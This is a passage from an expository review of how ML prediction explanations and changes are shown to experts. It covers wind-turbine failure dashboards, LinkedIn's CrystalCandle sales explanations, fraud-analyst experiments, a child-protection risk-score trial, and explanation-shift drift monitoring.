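| Total | | | −0.45 |

The changes in the top three rows add up to +0.289, yet the predicted risk fell. The other 315 features must have lowered the risk by more than these three raised it, whichever scale the contributions use. An analyst who read only these rows would see that the brake pressure and vibration now looked worse and the lost generation looked better, and might well expect the risk to have risen. Wang's table has no row for the remaining features. Adding one would show the analyst that the main reasons for the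 fall are further down the list.

Sorting by contribution avoids having to compare degrees with bars and millimetres per second. But the page subtracts one set of contributions from another, which, as shown earlier, can attribute part of the prediction change to a feature whose value stayed the same. Readers can spot such features by comparing the two columns of values.

### Forty minutes with two analysts

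Zytek later tried these pages with two of the analysts at Iberdrola. The pages were part of Sibyl, an interface system that Zytek had first developed for child welfare screening. By then, the comparison page could also compare different turbines at the same time. Another page, Change Over Time, plotted predictions and contributions for different lead times.

The analysts had 40 minutes to review 20 turbines from the training data as they would in their normal work. The models predicted failure for one turbine throughout the period shown. The prediction changed from normal to failure for two turbines, changed from failure back to normal for nine, and stayed normal for the other eight. The analysts then answered questions about what they would pass on to colleagues and how useful they found each page. The software also recorded what they did.

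Contrary to Zytek's expectations, the experts spent much less time on the pages for comparing times than on the summary of predictions and the page that explains a single prediction. One didn't use the comparison page at all. They did use Change Over Time to pick out the features that contributed most to changes in the predictions, and on average rated it better than "very useful". They were surprised that predictions went from failure back to normal. The comparison pages were meant to explain such changes, but the experts wanted a simple explanation on the summary page, where the question came up.

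The feature values were a bigger problem. The analysts confused them with contributions, and were also puzzled that features from the same signal could have very different contributions. For instance, the mean of a vibration signal might raise the predicted risk while its maximum lowered it. This can accurately describe the model, but an engineer can't do much with it. Zytek suggests adding up the contributions of all the features from one signal, and either hiding the feature values or replacing them with a simple plot of the signal. The analysts asked for a way to get back to the original readings.

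Neither analyst would have sent an urgent alert based on the tool alone. One would not have shared any of the explanations with colleagues, because they did not want to reveal the model's inner workings until people trusted the system more. The other would have reported the turbines with predicted failures, the components involved, and how the feature values for those components compared with those of other turbines in the wind farm.

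One analyst did see a use for raw values, but for comparing different turbines rather than the same turbine on different dates. This makes sense because turbines on the same farm have similar weather. Weather is unlikely to explain why one brake is hotter than the others on the same day, but a warm spell may explain why a brake is hotter than it was three weeks ago.

### How much two people can show

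Two analysts are enough to reveal some common problems. If a page would confuse half of all analysts, there is a 75% chance that it will confuse at least one of the two. If it would confuse one analyst in ten, the chance is only 19%. Two analysts can't show how common a problem is, because if one of them skips a page, the share of all analysts who would skip it could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. These figures assume that the two were picked at random from all turbine analysts, but they came from the team that had helped design the tool.

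The task may also explain why they made so little use of the comparison pages. They had 40 minutes to decide which of 20 turbines needed attention, or two minutes per turbine. Someone who had to explain why one turbine's risk had doubled since Friday might have used the pages differently. Time spent on a page is also an ambiguous measure of its usefulness, because the log will show little time on a page that answers a question in ten seconds.

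Excluding turbine WK001, which Wang had used in the demonstration, the analysts spent 17 minutes in the logs on explanations for turbines with predicted failures and just over one minute on the rest. With WK001 included, they spent more time on turbines that the models predicted would be normal, but much of that time went to exploring the tool with WK001.

The high ratings are weaker evidence than the confusion. Zytek warns that long-term collaborators tend to give vague praise when asked for feedback, and that watching people do realistic tasks reveals more. The trial had no comparison group and did not measure whether the analysts' decisions were right. The team had not put the tool into daily use. It planned to measure the share of alerts that the maintenance team considered worth investigating, because failures are too rare to count.

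### How LinkedIn produced its sentences

Sales staff at LinkedIn each manage a set of customer accounts and have to decide which to contact. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes a system that gave these staff written reasons for a model's predictions. By the end of 2020, the system's recommendations reached more than 5,000 sales representatives, who together managed over three million accounts.

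One of the models used more than 100 features to predict whether a customer would buy more job slots when renewing a contract. In an example from the paper, the model gives a customer a score of 0.85, higher than 98% of accounts. In the explanation, this score is "driven by" a list of facts, starting with "Paid job posts changed from 10 to 15 (+50%) in the last month."

The system built such sentences in three steps. It first used an attribution method to score each feature's importance for that customer. In the example, paid job posts last month had the highest score, 0.030.

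Next, the system used those scores to choose and rank the sentences. The developers had grouped related features by hand, such as views per job two months ago and views per job last month. Each group could produce one sentence, ranked by the highest importance score in the group. In another of the paper's examples, the two features for views per job score 0.2 and 0.6, so the sentence about views gets 0.6. A sentence about job slots gets 0.4, and one about the number of viewers gets 0.3. Since views and viewers give nearly the same information, the system keeps the sentence about views, which scores higher, and drops the one about viewers.

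Finally, the system filled in a template with the group's name, the earlier value, the later value and the percentage change. The importance scores determined only whether the sentence appeared and how high it was placed. The sentence described a change because the template was worded that way.

The developers could also give a lower weight in the ranking to features that helped the model but meant little to sales staff. They could set a minimum change too, so that a sentence about views per job appeared only if views had risen by more than 10%.

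### Why an important value may not mean an important change

The importance score in the example is for the number of paid job posts last month, which was 15. It reflects how having 15 posts affected the prediction compared with some reference, such as the average customer. The sentence is about a different comparison, the increase from 10 to 15.

Suppose the average customer has five paid job posts. Here are four invented ways in which a model could use last month's number, with everything else about the customer held fixed:

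| Effect on the model's output | Contribution of 15 posts, compared with 5 | Contribution of the rise from 10 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.030 above 8 posts | +0.030 | 0 |
| Adds 0.003 per post | +0.030 | +0.015 |
| Adds 0.030 above 12 posts | +0.030 | +0.030 |
| Adds 0.050 from 8 to 12 posts, and 0.030 above 12 | +0.030 | −0.020 |

All four models give last month's posts an importance of 0.030, so the system would display the same sentence in the same place. But the increase may have contributed everything, half, or nothing, or may even have lowered the score. In the first model, the customer was already well above the threshold a month earlier, so the large number of job posts matters and the "+50%" is irrelevant.

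Anyone who can query the model can check this by replacing last month's 15 with 10. CrystalCandle could also estimate importance from saved predictions without using the model, and then this check would not be possible.

Even this check doesn't explain why the customer's score has changed since a month ago. The sentence compares two features in the same row of data, "two months ago" and "last month". When the model scored the customer a month earlier, the 10 was in the "last month" column, and the "two months ago" column held an older figure. Explaining the change in the score would require comparing the complete current row with the complete row from a month earlier, and dozens of other features may also have changed between them.

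The sentence could still help a sales representative. A customer who advertises 50% more jobs may well need more job slots, regardless of how the model used that number. One representative told the team that most of the accounts were already familiar, but perhaps not for the reasons given, and that this suggested new ways to approach a customer. But the phrase "driven by" makes a claim about the model that the importance score doesn't support.

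### Clicks and sales

Before CrystalCandle, LinkedIn's alerts came from simple rules about changes in values. For instance, an alert might recommend trying to sell more job slots if views per job had gone up by more than 10% in the past month, or job posts by more than 20%. Yang and colleagues compared how often sales staff clicked on the two kinds of alert over the same three months:

| Products | Type of alert | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate |
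|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | CrystalCandle | 694 | 41 | 5.9% |
| Learning | Rules | 1,031 | 25 | 2.4% |
| Hiring | CrystalCandle | 7,188 | 167 | 2.3% |
| Hiring | Rules | 5,445 | 91 | 1.7% |

This comparison does not establish that explanations based on a model work better than raw changes, because the two kinds of alert also differed in which accounts they recommended, and LinkedIn did not assign them at random. The new alerts may have attracted clicks partly because they were new, although the team waited a month after the launch before counting clicks to reduce this effect. The published margins of error also treat each display of an alert as independent, even though the same person could see many alerts. Clicks indicate interest in an alert but do not show whether its explanation was correct or useful.

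The second test was a trial in which LinkedIn randomly assigned about 70% of each sales representative's accounts to a group that could have job slot alerts and 30% to a group that could not. After three months, 17.0% of the sales opportunities in the first group had led to a larger purchase, compared with 14.0% in the second (p = 0.084). Given the published standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 7. In a similar trial for LinkedIn's recruiting product, the rates were 9.6% and 5.9% (p = 0.214), but that trial took place during the hiring freezes of the COVID-19 crisis and included few sales.

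The paper also reports that average spending per account was about twice as high with job slot alerts, at $65,733 against $32,626. It gives a p-value of 0.074, but with standard errors of $4,703 and $4,500, a gap that large should have a p-value far below 0.001. At least one of these figures is probably wrong or comes from a different calculation.

Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the explanations worked, because the control group had no alerts. The accounts with alerts had a reminder, a prediction and a list of reasons, any of which could have increased sales. Representatives may simply have called more of the customers whose names appeared on the screen. Since each representative had accounts in both groups, they may also have neglected those without alerts, which would make the alerts look more effective than they were.

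To isolate the effect of the explanations, LinkedIn would have needed a group of accounts with the same alerts and scores but no explanations. To test whether using the model's importance scores to select sentences gave better ones, it could have selected sentences by largest percentage change for another group of accounts.

LinkedIn's later system has the same limitation. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes Account Prioritizer, which predicts how much each customer's spending will change and uses CrystalCandle to explain why. In a six-month trial with about 4,500 accounts in each group, renewal sales relative to target were 8.08% higher for accounts with scores and explanations than for control accounts, which had neither. The team considered giving the control accounts distorted scores as a placebo, but thought this would be less fair to the sales staff, whose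 pay could depend on the results.

Jena and colleagues learned from a focus group that sales staff wanted the reasons behind a score so they could check them against their own knowledge. An illustration of the new explanations includes both totals, such as 240 new employees in the past 12 months, and changes, such as a response rate that rose from 13% to 32%. This is an improvement in one respect, because a high level no longer has to be presented as a change. But the changes still came from the same kind of template, so the same doubt applies to them.

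### What to put on the screen

Neither project compared displays while holding everything else fixed, so their evidence for design choices is mainly about what goes wrong. The most useful choice is probably to show the change in a value separately from its effect on the prediction. A turbine display could have one column with "brake temperature: 50 to 58 °C" and another with "this change added 8 points to the risk". If nobody has calculated the effect, the wording should not imply one. LinkedIn's example could have read "This customer had 15 paid job posts last month, which raised the score. The month before, it had 10."

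When the model is available, the display should choose and order changes by how much each contributed to the change in prediction, measured from the old case. A minimum percentage change is a poor filter. In the earlier Monday-to-Friday example, a 10% minimum would have hidden the small rise in vibration that caused most of the increase in risk. LinkedIn's rule for views per job would also have hidden every decrease, even one that explained why a customer's score had dropped. If the list shows only the top few changes, a last row should give the total contribution of the rest, so that readers can see when the changes shown explain little of the change in prediction.

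Turbine engineers will usually want to see the original sensor readings, not a calculated feature such as the sum of a minimum. Adding up the contributions of features from the same signal shortens the list without changing its total, but it can hide large effects that cancel each other out, so the display should let users open a signal and see its separate features. It should also show whether the model or the lead time differs between the two predictions. Otherwise, people may search the readings for a cause that isn't there.

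The comparison should be easy to reach from where people notice a surprising prediction, which for the turbine analysts was the summary page. The analysts would also need to choose what to compare with, since another turbine on the same day can be more informative than the same turbine last month.

The wording of explanations needs testing with the people who will read them. One of LinkedIn's first explanations was "Distinct countries of job posts changed value". Sales staff couldn't tell whether this meant the countries where people had viewed the posts or the countries where the customer wanted to hire. Yang and colleagues learned of the confusion only after the launch, when readers told them. They then went through the explanations with sales staff and rewrote the unclear ones.

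## Whether people decide better with raw data, scores or explanations

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts measured how the same experts' decisions changed with what was on the screen, which neither the turbine trial nor LinkedIn's sales tests did. The analysts worked first from raw data, then with a model's score as well, and finally with explanations of the score. The raw data were the details of each payment and the history of the card or account, so an analyst could see that something had changed but had no list of the changes.

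### Three analysts, with and without a score

The setting was an online retailer whose random forest scores every payment for fraud. The retailer automatically approves payments with low scores and rejects those with high ones. Analysts review the uncertain ones in between.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had three of these analysts accept or decline 1,300 such payments, about half of them fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 with data only, 200 with the score added, and 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. An explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The contributions came from SHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME. TreeInterpreter follows a case through each tree and records how the average output changes at each test. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs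 for slightly altered copies of the case.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |

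With the score, the analysts decided 15 seconds faster but were right only about half the time. The fall in accuracy (p = 0.08) was significant only because the team had set its threshold at 10%. Accuracy was higher with every kind of explanation than with the score alone, but none of these differences was significant.

Part of the 11-point fall in accuracy comes from the higher share of fraud in the score stage. The published rates are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 payments in the data-only stage and 104 among 196 in the score stage. Because the analysts approved most payments, a higher share of fraud lowered their accuracy. With equal shares of fraud, accuracy would have been about 60% in the data-only stage and 53% in the score stage.

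Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score may have made decisions worse because the model was unsure about every payment in the study. The stages also ran in a fixed order, so practice or boredom could have affected the results.

LIME and TreeInterpreter gave different explanations of the same score. For the average payment, they had fewer than a quarter of their six features in common. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations. An analyst who used the explanations to decide where to look would have checked different parts of the record depending on which method the developers had installed.

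### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed fraud and a blocked customer, and to a $10 payment and a $1,000 one. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, ran a second experiment with the same retailer and three analysts, measuring money lost instead of accuracy. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments. Two extra conditions used fake explanations, one made up of randomly chosen features and the other of irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of the IP address.

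Their measure, *percent dollar regret*, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

percent dollar regret = (losses from missed fraud + losses from blocked customers) ÷ (revenue from all good customers)

For a payment of value v, they set the cost of a missed fraud at 3v, to cover the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. They set the cost of blocking a good customer at 0.8v, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth 3v. They value a good customer at 4v, the current payment plus those future purchases.

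Suppose 15 of 100 payments of $100 each are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time but loses 15 × $300 = $4,500, a regret of 13.2%. Another analyst who catches ten of the frauds but blocks 20 good customers is right only 75% of the time, yet loses $3,100, a regret of 9.1%.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Percent dollar regret | Fraud caught | Average time |
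|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 9.5 | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9 | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7 | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0 | 40.5% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6 | 38.7% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0 | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 9.7 | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

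Analysts had the highest accuracy and the worst regret with LIME. The differences in regret were not statistically significant, even when Amarasinghe and colleagues varied the assumed costs. Seeing the score significantly raised the analysts' accuracy, but almost entirely because they blocked fewer good customers, which is the less costly mistake.

The score also saved 28 seconds per payment, mostly because escalations fell from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, so this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. If senior analysts usually need only two minutes per escalation, the saving is much smaller.

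Analysts reached 81.9% accuracy when they saw SHAP explanations, but they did just as well with fake explanations made of random features, so the accuracy can't be credited to SHAP. They were slower with real explanations than with the score alone, significantly so with SHAP and TreeInterpreter. In interviews, one analyst described carefully checking the explanations against the data, while another had stopped using them when they didn't make sense. Analysts might do less of that checking on a normal working day.

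This is fairly good evidence that the explanations didn't help much, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. Each condition had only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 39% with LIME, and the true effect of adding LIME could plausibly be anywhere from a 26-point drop to a 5-point rise. Since missed fraud is the expensive mistake, a difference in regret could easily have gone undetected.

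### Why the two fraud studies disagree

In the 2021 experiment, the analysts were most accurate with data only. In 2022, they were least accurate with data only. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in design, especially the share of fraud, and the published figures allow a rough check. One can take the shares of fraud caught and good payments blocked in 2021, and work out what the accuracy would have been with 15% fraud:

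| Information shown | 2021, as published | 2021, recalculated for 15% fraud | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

After this adjustment, the two experiments' data-only results nearly match, and analysts in both did better with each of the three explanations than with data only. With explanations, they blocked fewer good payments but also caught less fraud, so their results look worse when half the payments are fraudulent and better when few are. Much of the disagreement between the experiments therefore came from how similar behaviour was counted.

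The score on its own lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022, whatever the share of fraud, so the recalculation doesn't explain this difference. The recalculation assumes that analysts would behave the same way at either fraud rate, but people used to approving most payments may do badly when half of them are fraudulent. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only about 200 payments per stage in 2021, or to the 2022 analysts being able to escalate the hardest cases.

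Both teams had to work with just three analysts because the retailer had no others. Neither team gave the analysts feedback on their mistakes, as their managers normally do. With that feedback, analysts might learn to use explanations better over time. Every accuracy figure for 2022 is below the 85% that an analyst would get by approving everything.

### A score with no reasons given

The fraud analysts reviewed payments that had already proved hard for the model to classify. A score might be more useful when it covers every case and summarizes a long record that people have little time to read.

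Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested the effect of a risk score at a child protection agency in Colorado. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers review new reports of possible abuse or neglect. For each report, they read out the allegation, look up the family's records and decide whether to send an investigator. From November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to have the score available or not, and a household that was reported again kept its original assignment. The trial covered 4,681 children.

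The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance of a child's removal from home within two years. It came from a lasso regression with several hundred possible features, mostly about the family's past contact with the agency. The full list of features was public, but the designers had agreed with the county not to disclose which ones the lasso kept. The workers therefore knew what sort of information went in, but not why a particular score was high. They could look up nearly all of that information themselves, and they had also just heard the new allegation, which the model didn't use.

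Grimon and Mills measured harm to children with an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child (p = 0.068).

The teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the score, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often when they could see it. But they seem to have chosen better with the score. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the control group. Among the children they did investigate, investigators found injuries in 11%, compared with 6% without the score.

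Access to the score may also have reduced unequal treatment. When workers couldn't see the score, they investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when workers could see it. The trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

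Although workers didn't follow the score, Grimon and Mills think it improved their decisions by sparing them some of the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation and on what had changed. The teams' notes give this some support. With the score available, the share that mentioned time or urgency, in words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose by 4.3 percentage points, and the share that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 points. This is weak evidence, since a team might write "prior" simply because it was discussing a score based on prior referrals.

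Harm fell mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This fits the theory, but without the score, children in those cases also came to more harm than children in other cases, so there was more harm to prevent.

The main result is encouraging but fragile. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the index that combines them, and a simple count of the visits fell by 13% (p = 0.10). They found no clear effect on new referrals or removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

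They also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured this rule, the teams with access to the score did at least as well as the rule across plausible values for the benefit of an investigation, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The trial can't show whether an explanation would have helped, because no group saw one. It suggests that experts can benefit from a score without knowing its exact features, at least when they understand what it leaves out. Supervisors interviewed at the end correctly recalled that the score summarised a family's history and did not cover every kind of risk. The lack of detail would matter more if an input were wrong, as in Allegheny County, because workers couldn't have checked which values had produced the score.

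### When experts call an explanation helpful

Child welfare workers do say that they want reasons. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, had 13 screeners work through descriptions of possible abuse with a risk score and several pages of explanation. The screeners completed 73 case analyses, and after each one they marked which pages had helped:

| Page | Share of analyses in which screeners called it helpful |
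|---|---|
| Each factor's value and contribution for this child | 91.8% |
| Typical factor values among past children with the same score | 20.5% |
| What the score would be if a factor changed | 16.4% |
| Which factors matter most to the model overall | 0% |

This is a clear preference for information about the case in hand. But the study could not measure whether the screeners made better decisions. To protect privacy, the team changed the names in real written reports and paired the reports with artificial values for the model's features, so there were no real outcomes to compare with the decisions. Some screeners noticed that the values didn't match the reports.

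The ratings may also be a poor guide to whether people decide well. Zytek and colleagues gave the same task to 12 data scientists and social scientists with no screening experience, who called the page of contributions helpful in 90.7% of analyses. One admitted that they had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred completely to the model. The non-experts reported relying heavily on the score in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners. If people who can't judge a case find the page as helpful as screeners do, the ratings probably reflect how easy the page is to read.

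The fraud analysts also felt better informed without making better decisions. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, and they rated the information more highly with LIME. When they were shown random or irrelevant features, they recognised that the information was poor and said so, but their decisions were not clearly different.

### Do experts need faithful or accurate explanations?

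Zytek and colleagues conclude that the screeners mostly wanted explanations that were accurate about the child, rather than faithful to the model. The way screeners work supports this. A team spends five to ten minutes on a referral, mostly on the details of the case. The screeners treated the score as one extra flag and showed almost no interest in how the model worked. When they thought a score was wrong, they tended to ignore it rather than look for the error.

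Most of what the screeners asked for, such as clearer wording and fewer factors on the screen, can be done without making the explanation less faithful to the model. The revised page uses their language and still describes the model.

Some screeners also used the page to judge the model. When asked what had lowered their trust in it, three mentioned an important fact it had ignored, and two thought it gave some factors the wrong weight. One of those two objected that young children left alone were still a concern despite the family's past involvement with the agency. The screener could raise this objection only because the page showed the weight the model had used.

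The case for explanations that are faithful to the model is strongest when the model is faulty. Suppose a failed lookup, like those in Allegheny County, makes the model count no past referrals for a family that has six. A faithful explanation would show that "no past referrals" lowered the score. A screener with the family's file open could see the error and disregard the score. An explanation written to be accurate about children in general might correctly show that past referrals raise the risk, but this would hide the error.

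Whether raw data, scores or explanations help most depends on the task. Someone with two minutes left to decide about a child mainly needs facts about the child, while someone checking whether to trust the score needs to know what produced it. The screeners similarly thought the page for trying out different values could mislead people during a decision but could be useful when supervisors review decisions later. With a good model, a faithful explanation can both inform readers about the child and show what produced the score, if its features mean something to them.

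### Which explanations help with which task

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested whether different tasks call for different explanations. They asked people recruited online to assess imaginary alien patients, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The explanations were lists of contributions, presented as advice from an "alien researcher". Each participant learned from 10 examples with correct answers and then answered 30 test questions.

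The lists came in four versions. A *faithful* list described as exactly as possible how the model behaved near the patient's current measurements. A *sparse* list kept only one or two features and set the rest to zero. A *robust* list stayed the same from patient to patient. The fourth version was both sparse and robust.

One task was to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement, the alien's glow, to make a diagnosis. Participants did clearly better with the faithful list than with any of the others. The doctor often gave glow only a small weight, so a sparse list left it out. Other short lists could easily omit an improper feature with a small effect, including the six features shown to the fraud analysts and the ten of 461 that the revised page for screeners shows by default.

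In another task, which was to predict the diagnosis, participants did better with the faithful list than with the one that was both sparse and robust, but the other differences were less clear. Under time pressure, none of the differences was clear across all participants, perhaps because the task involved a lot of mental arithmetic.

In the task closest to explaining a prediction change, participants judged whether a patient's risk score had gone up or down. They saw the original measurements, the score, how one measurement had since changed, and the list of contributions. This time the robust list worked best, though across all participants it was clearly better only than the sparse one.

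That has more to do with the size of the change than with fidelity. The model combined a steady trend with rapid ups and downs. One term was 20x + 5 sin(20x), where x is a measurement. At x = 0.16 the slope is about −80, so a list that is faithful near that point shows the score falling as x rises. If x goes up to 0.46, extrapolating from the slope gives a fall of 24, but the term actually rises by 7.4. The robust list gave the long-run trend of +20 per unit, which at least has the right sign. Anyone able to query the model could have calculated the effect of the actual change, known as a forward marginal effect, and that figure would have been both faithful and useful.

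The robust list may also have succeeded because it never changed and so was easy to ignore. In their written strategies, several participants who saw this list described working out from the examples which measurements raised or lowered the score, then ignoring the list. Every participant saw some list of contributions, so the experiment can't show whether any of them would have done better with only the changes in measurements.

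The groups were also small, with about ten people for each combination of task and list, because only 156 of the 287 recruits passed a check that they had understood the instructions. Nofshin and colleagues found more of the differences they had predicted when they compared only the better-performing half of each group. But choosing people by their results hides much of the variation between them, so those comparisons look more certain than they are. Experts would also bring knowledge that the use of alien patients was meant to rule out. For example, an engineer who sees that a brake is hotter already has some idea whether that is a bad sign, even without a list of contributions.

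## Checking many predictions at once: when the data shift and the model does not respond

Operators who receive thousands of predictions a week can't study each change separately, so many use software that compares recent data with older data and alerts them when the two look different. *Input drift* is a change over time in the distribution of the data a model receives. A drift alert is as hard to interpret as a large change in one reading, because inputs can drift a long way without affecting the predictions, and predictions can also become badly wrong without any drift.

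### Drift without errors, and errors without drift

In the earlier Monday-to-Friday model, wind speed has a weight of zero, temperature adds a little to the log-odds, and vibration above 4 mm/s adds 1.5. Suppose the model scores 1,000 turbines in July and again in January. The average wind speed rises from 6 to 12 m/s, while temperature and vibration keep the same distribution. (A real winter would also lower the brake temperature.) The drift alert goes off, but the distribution of predictions doesn't change.

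Now suppose the inputs stay the same, but the operator fits new brake pads that tolerate vibration. At any time, 200 of the 1,000 turbines vibrate above 4. At 60 °C the model gives each of them a 37.8% risk, so it predicts about 76 failures among them. That was correct for the old pads, but with the new ones these turbines fail no more often than the rest, at 11.9%, so only about 24 fail. The model now overestimates failures in this group more than threefold, although its inputs and predictions have not changed. Such a change in the relation between the features and the outcome is called *concept shift*.

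*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring that is possible before outcomes are known from monitoring that is possible only afterwards. Without outcomes, nobody can measure a model's accuracy, and often nobody can estimate it. Turbine operators are usually in this position because failures are rare.

### Comparing contributions instead of inputs

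Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, suggest monitoring the features' contributions. An *explanation shift* is a difference between the distribution of contributions on old data and on new data. Their method has five steps:

1. Set aside some old cases that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate each feature's contribution to each prediction, for these old cases and for the new ones. They mostly use Shapley values.
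3. Label every case "old" or "new", and train a second model, the detector, to guess the label from the contributions alone.
4. Test the detector on cases it has not seen. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it rates a random new case as more likely to be new than a random old one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.
5. If the score is clearly above 0.5, look at which contributions the detector relies on.

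Mougan and colleagues read a high score as a sign that the model is behaving differently. The model is still the same function, but different features now account for its predictions. In the turbine example, wind speed can't raise the score because its contribution is always zero.

One of the paper's examples shows what the method can add to a check of the predictions. The model is f = x₁ + x₂. In the old data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges have swapped. Measured from the old averages, the contributions are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5:

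| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| x₂ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Contribution of x₁ | −0.5 to +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.5 |
| Contribution of x₂ | −0.5 to +0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3, average 2 | 1 to 3, average 2 |

The predictions have the same distribution in both periods, so monitoring them would not reveal the shift. The contributions from the two periods don't overlap, so a detector that uses them could achieve a perfect score of 1.

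A simple check of the inputs would also have caught this swap. As long as the model and the reference case stay fixed, contributions can't shift unless the inputs do, because the inputs then determine them. The predictions can't shift unless the contributions do, because each prediction is a sum of contributions plus a constant. Checking the contributions therefore mainly filters out input drift that makes no difference to the model.

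### How well it worked

Mougan and colleagues compared their method with several others by creating shifts of increasing size and checking whether each method's measure rose in step. In one test, two features became more and more correlated while each kept its own distribution. In another, they trained a model to predict income without any data on one ethnic group, then added more and more people from that group. These are the correlations between each measure and the size of the shift, with boosted trees as the model:

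| What the method compares | Features become correlated | New group appears |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, using a detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, using a detector | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, using a detector | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Comparing inputs one at a time fails when only the correlation between them changes. The model in that test included the product x₁ × x₂, with both features averaging zero. Each feature's contribution to the product is x₁x₂/2. As the features become correlated, the average product rises above zero and the average contributions rise too, but each feature's own distribution stays the same. In a similar test with 50,000 cases and a correlation of only 0.2, comparing the inputs separately found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while comparing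 the contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

The advantage over comparing predictions is tiny in both tests, and comparing predictions is much simpler. The correlations don't show how early each method would detect a shift, or how often it would raise a false alarm. The stronger argument for using contributions is that they help identify which features are involved. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to 2018 data from other places. California in 2018 differed least from the original data, and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in the contributions of place of birth. For a model that predicted employment, the main difference in Puerto Rico was in the contributions of citizenship. A list of drifting inputs would be the same for both models, so it could not have shown this difference.

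The detector's score has no universal cutoff. For the same shift, the score ranged from 0.52 to 0.625 depending on the types of model that Mougan and colleagues used for the predictions and for the detector. An operator could get a baseline by running the detector on two past periods in which the model worked well, ideally from the same season.

### What it misses

The method can't detect the new brake pads, because vibration above 4 still adds 1.5 to the log-odds. Only the failure records show that this contribution is now wrong. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022) first presented explanation shift as a possible indicator of falling performance. In 2025, Mougan and colleagues stated that the method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy.

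The method can also raise an alarm when the model is working well. In a hot summer, for example, the contributions of brake temperature will rise across the fleet, and this rise is correct if hot brakes fail more often.

Contributions can help with concept shift once outcomes are available. One can train another model on the recent outcomes and compare the two models' contributions for the same cases. For the turbines, the contribution of high vibration would fall from 1.5 in the old model to about zero in the new one. One can also attribute a model's errors, rather than its predictions, to its features. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) report using their tools to find which features were making a hospital's model less accurate over time. That model predicted how long procedures would take, so the outcomes were known soon afterwards.

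### A new product or a failing bearing?

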